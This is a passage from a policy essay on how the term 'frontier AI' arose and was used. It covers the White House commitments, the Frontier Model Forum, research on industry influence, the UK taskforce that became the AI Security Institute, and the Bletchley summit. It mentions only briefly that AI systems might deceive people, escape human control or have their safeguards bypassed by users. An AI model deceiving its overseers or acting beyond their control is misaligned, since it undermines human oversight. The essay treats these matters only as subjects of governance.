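Eight more companies signed up in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text that the government published that month, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the scope to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Under the July wording, a company that lagged behind the leaders could have signed and had no obligations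 for its models until one of them overtook GPT-4. Under the September wording, the commitments apply to its next big improvement. The industry frontier was the measure for less than two months, although the phrases "frontier AI safety" and "frontier AI systems" stayed in the text.

The commitments were also weak on enforcement. Some called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) reported that they didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to their word.

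### The Forum's impossible definition

One of the July commitments was to set up or join a forum that would develop shared standards for "frontier AI safety". Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one. Silicon Republic (2023) noticed that its objectives were not very different from what the companies had just promised the White House. The joint announcement, in the copy published by Anthropic (2023), gives the Forum four aims:

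- to advance safety research, including independent and standardised tests of models
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models
- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies
- to support applications that address society's greatest challenges

The examples under the Forum's last aim are climate change, early detection of cancer and cyber threats, in the same words as the eighth White House commitment. The companies therefore appear to have created the Forum at least partly to keep a promise they had just made.

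The announcement defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model. GPT-4 did not qualify because it was itself one of the most advanced existing models, and its successor would be excluded for the same reason once it was released.

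The membership rule made this worse. Members had to "develop and deploy frontier models (as defined by the Forum)", show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. A company might be developing a model that exceeded all existing ones, but once deployed, that model would itself be an existing model, so no company could meet the condition, including the four that wrote it.

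Nobody seems to have applied the rule this way, and the founders probably meant companies that build models which, when new, surpass earlier ones. The wording resembles the White House clause, where "more powerful than the current industry frontier" makes sense because the companies were making promises about models they had not yet released. But an entry rule has to describe companies as they are. The 2023 definition could not do that, so admission must have depended on somebody's judgement of which companies were close enough to the frontier.

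The Forum has since replaced the definition. Its *Our mission*, as of September 2026, describes frontier AI broadly as the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art. The Forum's membership test is more exact and requires a frontier model to outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

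Suppose one company releases the best model in January 2025 and a rival releases a slightly weaker one that June. The rival's model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use since June 2024 or earlier. It stops being frontier in January 2026, when the better model has been in wide use for a year. The word "other" removes the old contradiction, since a model does not have to outperform itself, and the twelve-month period allows companies somewhat behind the leader to qualify. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the state of the art to include more organisations that could contribute. This is close to the "thicker" frontier that Toner and Fist described in 2023.

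The definition remains relative, even though a model can qualify through assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model that was unusually good at virology, for example, might count even if its general scores were ordinary, but it would still have to outperform older models at virology. A model only as dangerous as last year's best would not qualify on that ground, although it could do as much harm.

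### Who belongs to it

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, according to its *Publications*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (December 2025) lists one board member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and Inflection is the only one of the seven original signatories not on the list.

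The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions have become stricter on safety. Its *Membership* page requires a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for dealing with them. The company must also have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The technical condition is looser than in 2023. A company now needs the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, while the 2023 rule required both. A company that mainly runs other developers' models for customers could presumably qualify.

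The Forum is small for a body with such members. Its revenue, which comes from members' fees, was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. It also manages what remains of the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the four founders set up with philanthropic donors. One grant from the fund paid for a 322-question test of how well models can help with practical problems in virus research. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

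Three of the Forum's four original aims survive as its "core mandates". The fourth, supporting applications that address climate change or cancer, is no longer among them. The Forum now concentrates on public safety and security, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum thus combines both definitions of frontier AI, since companies qualify for membership by being ahead of others and then work on these dangers. This may be why its members have rarely needed to choose between the definitions.

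### Does the word flatter the companies?

"Frontier" is a compliment, and in 2023 four companies applied it to themselves without any outside body having ranked them. They wrote the definition, made meeting it a condition of joining the Frontier Model Forum, and invited others to apply. A university department or consumer group can't become a member because it doesn't build or run the models, even if it knows a great deal about how AI affects people.

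A critic can go further and argue that the label turns a commercial lead into a claim to expertise. If the most important risks come from frontier models, the companies that make those models presumably understand the risks best, and a government that wants to regulate has to ask them how. The Forum's record gives this argument some support. It joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024, sent five comments to American government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. The comments are weak evidence, since anyone can answer a public request for them, but the testimony is stronger because a congressional committee chooses its witnesses.

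A Forum brief from May 2025 describes an "emerging industry consensus" on how capable in biology a model must be before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Companies are proposing the point at which their own products become dangerous enough to need special treatment. They may well be right about where that point lies, but few outsiders have the data to check.

In early 2024, Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, published *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*. It argued that a handful of firms controlled the data, labour and computing infrastructure, and increasingly also determined "what counts as the leading edge for AI innovation". Without coordinated global regulation, it said, these firms had created their own forums for setting standards, which had become the real centre of the industry's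 governance. Myers West doesn't discuss the word "frontier" or name the Frontier Model Forum, but her description fits the Forum.

### What the research on influence can show

The best evidence on whether companies steer AI policy comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts were American, with a few from the European Union and Britain. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

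Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a table of channels through which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or deciding which problems and solutions get discussed, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in nine, and the status that officials grant to technical experts and company executives in seven. Showing people a list may have raised all these counts, but it can't easily explain the gaps between them, because only one interviewee picked delaying official procedures, which was also on the list.

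Some of the answers resemble the criticism of "frontier". One think-tank executive worried that companies' own safety policies and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law because this would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to generated text and images causes other uses of AI, such as policing and surveillance, to be ignored.

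The study gives much less support to the idea that the companies had already won, since most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. Most mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas critics in the licensing dispute expected heavy rules that would keep newcomers out. Only three talked about companies using policy against competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model might cost a billion dollars.

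None of the examples of agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues report concerns the word "frontier". They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. To show that the word contributed to capture, somebody would have to find a government that chose a worse rule because of it. The interviews establish that many informed people think companies shape the terms of debate. A label that companies promote is a plausible way to do this, along with lobbying, research grants and much else.

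Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a collection compiled by experts and 75 from Reuters coverage around the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Using a list of 27 mechanisms, they counted 249 instances. The list includes governments "adopting industry framing" and companies setting standards in consortia without other affected groups. A critic might see both in the Forum's history.

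These numbers are uncertain because the two people who labelled each article separately at first agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and had no label in common on 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The authors say they did not try to measure how much capture takes place. The arguments that most often accompanied capture were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of the articles, and that it is red tape, in 15%. A company that wants to avoid regulation can use either argument without mentioning dangerous frontier models, and it might do better not to mention them.

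### The price of the label

The main reply to the critics is that a company that says it makes frontier models is accepting that any law on frontier models applies to it. The July paper proposed audits and perhaps licences for these models, and few industries would choose a flattering label that brought such rules with it.

Companies have fought rules aimed at the most advanced AI models. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by raising its compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. The French developer Mistral lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. The Act uses the term "general-purpose" AI, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a Californian bill, SB 1047, that had "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models" in its full title. All three companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the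 time. The governor vetoed the bill.

The reply is right that the label can be burdensome for companies and that people who want strict rules have good reasons to use it. But a company can enjoy being called a leader and still resist the duties that come with it. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The best outcome for such a company would be to be called a frontier developer without being regulated as one, which is roughly the position American developers have been in at the federal level for most of the time since July 2023.

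### Pacing the frontier, and selling it

In 2026 people inside the companies began to use the word "frontier" in calls for restraint. In July employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, his essay of some 3,800 words supported slower development, government oversight and cooperation between companies. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. The frontier in both titles is a moving line, much as in Anthropic's *Core views* of 2023. Amodei now wanted everybody to move that line more slowly, whereas *Core views* had argued that Anthropic needed to stay near it.

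InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objected to the leading laboratories' calls for restraint. He argued that these could help the laboratories keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Lawyers worried that an agreement between competitors to slow down might break American antitrust law by restricting output. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, thought the companies could work together without one.

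The companies' next move gave Gomez's argument some support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's reported name and says it is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they now intend to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The comparison with FINRA is awkward because FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An authority that answered to nobody outside the industry would be much closer to what Myers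 West described.

InfoCom reports, however, that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators. If it passes, the word "frontier" will be tied to a legal duty. A skeptic would say that the largest companies can most easily afford evaluators, and that OpenAI had already promised to bring some in.

The companies also used "frontier" in their marketing. Microsoft's 2025 *Work Trend Index* described a new kind of business, the "Frontier Firm", in which staff work alongside AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Amazon's cloud division presented a set of "frontier agents" for software work that December, and in February 2026 OpenAI gave the name Frontier to a platform on which businesses run their agents. The word also appears in job titles such as "Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs",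 held by Google DeepMind's representative on the Forum's board.

The charge of flattery fits these products best. A company can be a Frontier Firm in Microsoft's sense without training a model or being tested for dangerous capabilities. The term now also flatters the customers who buy the products, and its meaning is back to roughly what it was in the Chinese news reports of 2018. Amodei's readers could come across the word as a warning in the same week that Microsoft's customers saw it as a reason to buy.

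## The UK taskforce that changed its name

Between April 2023 and February 2025, one British government body had four names: the Foundation Model Taskforce, the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute. It was called the Frontier AI Taskforce for eight weeks, from 7 September to 2 November 2023. Its job also changed, from helping Britain build and use AI to testing the most advanced models for dangers, and that change had begun before the government put "frontier" in the name.

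### A taskforce for building and using AI

The government announced the taskforce on 24 April 2023, gave it £100 million and modelled it on the Covid vaccine taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it would give Britain "sovereign" capability in foundation models and encourage businesses and public services to use them. The money would go into infrastructure and buying AI for public services, where ministers expected the first pilots within six months. They hoped AI would speed up diagnoses and give teachers more time to teach, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth.

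Safety was part of the plan from the start. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and promised that the taskforce would prioritise it. But in April safety was largely a way to encourage adoption, because people and businesses would use AI more readily if they trusted it. The AI Council, an advisory body, listed similar aims in a policy paper on foundation models, including productivity and responsible adoption. Even its national security aim was to secure British access to cutting-edge AI.

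The taskforce's emphasis shifted toward safety research on 18 June, when the government appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the autumn summit as "a key focus" for the coming months. By then, AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models for research. The appointment came 18 days before Anderljung and colleagues posted *Frontier AI Regulation*, while the taskforce still had its first name.

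### What happened to the other aims

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name on 7 September in its first progress report, which Hogarth wrote. He gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason. For example, a model that approaches human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, and one that is good at biology could help somebody plan a biological attack. Twelve days later, in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating such risks. "Acknowledged" seems accurate, because the taskforce had been moving into that role since June.

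The taskforce kept its older aims but gave them lower priority. According to the government's press release, which Security on Screen reposted, it would start with safety research and, in the coming months, turn to "the other two parts of its mission", which were finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's capabilities. Hogarth described this to a House of Lords committee as "a sequencing challenge".

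The taskforce never reached the rest of the sequence. Its second progress report came out on 30 October, just after the six-month deadline for the first pilots, and mentions no pilots. Three days later the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and left the other two aims with its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department may well have pursued them, but the experts the taskforce had recruited were no longer responsible for them.

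The government also began to describe the money differently. In April, ministers had promised the £100 million for infrastructure and public services. In September, a government representative told the newspaper *The National* that it backed "vital AI safety research" and was more than any other government had dedicated to AI safety, according to *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats* (O'Callaghan, 2023). *Computer Weekly* likewise wrote that the government had created the taskforce to advance safety research, which fits the June announcement better than the April one.

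### Where the definition came from

Some reports of the renaming included a definition. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" whose possible capabilities are "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". The July summary that Anderljung and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI has the same 20-word definition, with identical punctuation. The full paper has "pose severe risks to" instead of "severely threaten", so whoever supplied the definition probably took it from the summary.

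Nerlich, who noticed the resemblance that October, attributed the wording to the government's announcement. She was probably right, because UKTN printed it in quotation marks on the day of the renaming and O'Callaghan used the same words later that month. But the definition doesn't appear in Security on Screen's copy of the press release, so officials may have given it to journalists separately.

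The match suggests that someone involved in the announcement had read the summary or got the wording from someone who had. It doesn't show that the summary caused the renaming or the change of remit, which ministers had announced before the summary existed.

The two groups had other ways to exchange ideas. Anderljung had spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to AI regulation, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast. One question in the July summary was how its proposals would fit with the Foundation Model Taskforce. Two of Anderljung's co-authors on the full paper later worked with the taskforce. When the first progress report came out, Divya Siddarth was due to join on secondment from a non-profit, and Jade Leung had moved there from OpenAI by the end of October. Leung's move came too late to explain the September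 definition, but it shows how small this community was.

The September wording is weak evidence of influence by AI companies, because it came from a research institute and the companies' own definition, published by the Frontier Model Forum in July, didn't mention danger. By October, the government had moved towards the companies' version. GO-Science (2023), the government's science office, gave the "chosen definition" as versatile general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government may have borrowed this from the Forum, whose wording is similar but lacks "match or", which lets existing models qualify.

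### The taskforce's experts and their connections

By September the taskforce had seven outside advisers. Three worked in national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI team leader who worked on making advanced AI do what people intend. The others were Matt Clifford, an investor who was preparing the summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor.

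The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Hogarth about this group on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding pointed out that it had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Mary Warnock, whose report had guided British policy on fertility treatment and embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding also doubted that AI researchers alone could design good safeguards.

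Hogarth asked for patience, since he had been in the job for 11 weeks and would appoint more advisers. He argued that security risks affect ordinary people too, and gave the example of WannaCry, a cyberattack that cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 National Health Service trusts. WannaCry illustrates how much harm a cyberattack can do, but it isn't evidence of how much AI would add to the danger, which his taskforce was supposed to determine.

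Others thought the taskforce was too close to industry. Nerlich understood this to be part of the criticism from Jack Stilgoe, the science policy researcher who had complained about the word "frontier". Stilgoe also thought the taskforce neglected social issues. The taskforce did have many links to AI companies. Some of its researchers had worked at Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and Hogarth had invested in AI companies. He told the peers that he and the ministry's most senior civil servant had gone through every investment and agreed which ones he should sell. He called selling the shares "reasonably expensive", and the job was unpaid. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, wanted the ministry to publish what it had done about these conflicts, and Hogarth agreed that it should do so once the sales were complete. Stilgoe's concern, however, was closer to an outlook shared with industry,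 which selling shares can't remove.

The taskforce also had links to organisations that focus on extreme risks. One partner was the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction in May. Another, ARC Evals, studied catastrophic risks and had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, joined in October. But the taskforce did some work on the subjects its critics cared about. The Collective Intelligence Project, Siddarth's non-profit, was to help it develop tests of social effects. In October the taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's team on ethics and accountability in machine learning, to work on social harms.

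Another objection was that the taskforce concentrated on the wrong models. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that publishes its models, told the Lords committee that most uses of AI would need only small models that businesses could adapt and inspect themselves. He wanted the government to support these as well as models from "two, three or maybe four companies" around San Francisco, and said France had just put €40 million into open-source development. His company stood to gain from this policy, but the money and attention given to frontier models came partly at the expense of the April plans.

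Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, supported the idea of a taskforce but doubted its design. He said a central group of specialists can quickly bring expertise into an organisation but struggles to spread it. Lawrence had led a group that collected project ideas for the taskforce. Some of these projects would have had the taskforce's experts work alongside other staff, such as those in government call centres. He also asked why the Ministry of Defence wasn't doing the security work.

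### Could the state check the companies' claims?

Hogarth's main reply to the critics was that the government needed its own experts. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for dangers before releasing it and published a summary of the results. Hogarth thought this effort was earnest, but he didn't want the public to rely on companies "marking their own homework". When he arrived in June, the ministry had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. By 12 September the taskforce had ten, although companies were offering such researchers ten times the pay.

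The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from three in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October, according to its second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). These figures show that the government could recruit experts, which many people had doubted. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had said in May that nobody in government could get AI right. But the researchers' experience doesn't show whether the taskforce's tests were any good.

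The reply also weakens the complaint about links to companies. In 2023 most people who knew how to test the largest models worked for the companies that built them or for the few organisations that those companies gave access to their models. A government that refused to hire from either group would have had to rely on the companies' own claims about what their models could do.

The taskforce's need for access to the models was a more serious limit on its independence, because access depended on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised access, but no law required it. In April 2024 the press reported that many companies had still not let the institute test their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg of Meta said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

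### The institutes that followed

The new institute kept the taskforce's chair, advisers and researchers. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers planned four areas of testing:

- capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, for example in cyberattacks or biology
- effects on society, such as biased answers and harm to democracy
- the security of the models and how easily users can get round their safeguards
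- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving people

Ministers now called "frontier AI" a "contested" term and used it loosely for the cutting edge of the technology. They also let the institute test narrow systems with a high potential for harm, though the September and October definitions had both excluded such systems.

The institute was not a regulator and would not certify models as safe or decide whether a company could release them. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed it. They had little to lose by doing so, because it could not stop a release. Its funding was more secure than the taskforce's, with annual money promised for the rest of the decade if the need continued. By mid-2024, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024),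 it had over 30 technical researchers and Leung was its chief technology officer.

In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Observers took this as a sign that it would no longer focus on issues such as algorithmic bias, which had been part of its work on AI's effects on society. If they were right, the institute now looks for fewer kinds of harm. Dropping "frontier" from the name in 2023 had widened the range of systems it could test, although the taskforce's other two aims moved to the ministry at the same time.

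The institute still calls the models it tests "frontier" models. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines results from its tests. A summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, lists chemistry, biology and cyberattacks among the report's subjects. Hogarth had cited the same dangers in September 2023 as reasons for the new name. The summary also says that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology well exceeded that of people with doctorates. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), officials cautioned that the results came from controlled tests, not real-world use. A model that knows more biology than an expert may still be of limited help to someone without laboratory experience who wants to make a weapon.

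*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety. The three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which supplied the September definition, so they are not neutral. But the former taskforce is still testing models after three changes of name, which gives their view some support.

A later government returned to the aims of April 2023. Its *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, to promote growth and change public services. The government said this would put AI at the very centre of government "for the first time", although the Foundation Model Taskforce had also reported directly to the prime minister.

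## The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government brought about 150 people from governments, companies, universities, unions, charities and campaign groups to Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI. The government's definition of the term helped determine which models they discussed, and the government decided separately which dangers to concentrate on. Critics tended to attack the definition and the choice of dangers together, although a person could accept one and reject the other.

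### Where the government drew the line

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short introduction to the event published in late September, set out the summit's scope. It used the relative definition, under which frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The definition doesn't mention danger, but the government used it because officials wanted the summit to deal with AI's most dangerous capabilities. They expected to find these at the frontier of general-purpose AI and in some narrow systems, those built for a single task or a small set of tasks. The government thus treated being among the most advanced models as a proxy for being dangerous, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had made danger itself the condition for counting as frontier AI.

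A diagram in the government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, shows the summit's scope. The summit would cover frontier AI, such as the best large language models, and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It would not cover low-risk narrow systems or "sub-frontier" foundation models. Officials therefore judged narrow systems by their danger but general-purpose models by how they compared with the leading ones, so a language model a generation behind was out of scope regardless of its capabilities.

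In 2023 this probably made little difference. If the best models gave attackers only slight help, as one of the summit's working groups concluded, weaker models presumably gave them even less. The arrangement would fail once a leading model became seriously dangerous, because other developers would build equally dangerous models a year or two later, when those models might no longer count as frontier models.

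The discussion paper also could not fully exclude narrow AI. It left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. But its pages on biological weapons had to cover some narrow tools, because a general-purpose model might help a less skilled person use them.

On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) includes some narrow AI in the frontier if it "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The same sentence ends with the condition that systems match the most advanced models of the time, but it is unclear whether this applies to narrow AI. If it does, using the definition would require deciding how a narrow system such as a protein-design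 tool could match a general-purpose model such as GPT-4.

The governments mentioned danger again when they discussed who is responsible for safety. They said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility", especially for systems that are unusually powerful and potentially harmful. The governments seem to have wanted to combine the convenience of the relative definition with the seriousness of the one based on danger.

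### Two risks in focus

The summit focused on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people supposed to be in charge of it.

The government named three other problems that both the most advanced models and more ordinary ones could cause: misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. It thought existing international processes and national policies could handle these best. The international processes included work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe, along with the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. For the UK, it pointed to the proposals in its white paper on AI regulation.

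The meeting was somewhat broader than this plan. Four of the eight roundtables on the first day were about risks, and one of these, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, dealt with AI's effects on society, including elections, crime and global inequality. According to her summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), known frontier AI posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The word "existential" was a pointed choice, because in these debates it usually referred to human extinction.

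The discussion paper was also broader, with sections on the quality of public information, jobs and bias. It gave recruitment, lending and healthcare as examples of areas where biased decisions can do great damage, and warned that a few developers might come to dominate the market. It also acknowledged that many experts thought a loss of control very unlikely, and that some thought the subject distracted people from present harms, so officials knew about the main objection to their summit a week before it began. The outside experts who commented on a draft included Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against licensing in June.

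The results were less balanced than the discussions. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier. For the frontier, they agreed on several new things:

- Governments would develop their own tests for the next generation of models, and the companies would support independent testing.
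- Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science.
- South Korea and France would host further summits.

The governments at the summit mostly responded to current harms by welcoming work that other bodies were already doing, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty about AI and human rights. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa, but the money was mainly meant to spread AI's benefits.

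### The critics' case

Jack Stilgoe, who had complained that industry was setting the summit's terms, also thought the risks on its agenda were mostly imaginary. On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made a similar complaint in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

Three groups coordinated the open letter: the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. The signatories included the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, and international federations that represent tens of millions of workers. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and some members of the House of Lords also signed.

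The letter described the summit as a closed event that was "overly focused on speculation" about the remote risks of frontier systems, and pointed out that the companies building these systems wanted to shape the rules. Its examples of harm were people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by one for a loan, and people living under biometric surveillance or "discredited predictive policing", in which software forecasts crime. It also mentioned artists and small businesses being squeezed out as a few technology companies gained power.

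The letter's demands were modest by comparison. The signatories wanted the people most exposed to such harms to participate as equals in the summit and the work that followed. They argued that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not ask the government to drop extreme risks from its agenda.

*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the press release that Connected by Data issued with the letter, quotes sharper comments from the organisers. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale". If she was right, the government was overlooking some harms that it was responsible for. Kate Bell of the TUC said AI was helping to decide who gets hired and fired, but working people had no say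 in how.

All three organisations were due to speak the next day at the AI and Society Forum, a separate event in London. The government had also held four official events in October, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK, and promised to use the results in its planning. The signatories clearly did not consider these events a substitute for an invitation to the summit.

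In Amnesty International's own statement, *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija, who led its work on algorithms, warned against letting "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" lead the summit. ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, called the guest list "far from inclusive" in *AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), the list had 40 entries under industry and related organisations. Thirty-four were technology companies, and half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

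Some of the critics took part in the summit, and on its first day twelve civil society organisations and individuals among them published a joint statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group. The statement was more specific than the letter. Its signatories called for laws that would require independent testing of AI systems at every stage, provide for liability and compensation when the systems cause harm, and give regulators the power to punish companies. They thought a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security already justified such laws, and that enforcing existing law should come first.

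They also objected to treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts on AI risk. This objection connects most directly to the word "frontier", because an organiser of a meeting about the most advanced models can hardly leave out the handful of companies that build them and know most about them. A trade unionist who knows a great deal about hiring software then seems peripheral. This benefits the companies whether or not they chose who was invited.

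The statement's signatories surprisingly included Schaake, who had chaired one of the roundtables, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. A person could worry about catastrophe and still think that the summit had neglected everyday harm.

David Leslie and 16 co-authors took the argument about power furthest in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (Leslie, Ashurst et al., 2024). They asked who defines the agenda of frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it and who stands to gain or lose from it. According to the EUI's summary, these questions are more fundamental than those about unforeseen capabilities and pre-release testing that took up so much of the summit. The summary also contrasts the dramatic language of the autumn's meetings with their results: voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch institutes.

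Leslie and colleagues wanted AI to become a global public utility under democratic control. That is a much bigger change than anything the governments at Bletchley Park considered, and many people who agree with them about the problem would reject their solution. A utility would still need somebody to test its models, so their proposal is compatible with the summit's work on testing. Their argument has an advantage over Stilgoe's because it doesn't depend on the extreme risks being imaginary. If a few companies are building something that could cause a catastrophe, it matters more who controls those companies.

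Sunak's later career has added new grounds for suspecting industry influence. After leaving office he became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the UK government's letter of advice on that job, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, calls him the "driving force" behind the summit. None of this shows that Anthropic or any other company influenced his decisions in 2023.

### Narrowing by developer and narrowing by risk

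The criticism that "frontier" narrows governance combines two separate claims: that the term limits attention to a few large developers, and that it limits attention to extreme risks. A rule that made only the five largest developers test their models for racial bias would be narrow in the first way but not the second. A ban on using any software to help someone make biological weapons would be narrow only in the second way.

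Applying the summit's criteria to some simple cases shows how far apart the two can be:

| Case | Was the system in scope? | Was the risk in focus? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading chatbot helps with a cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
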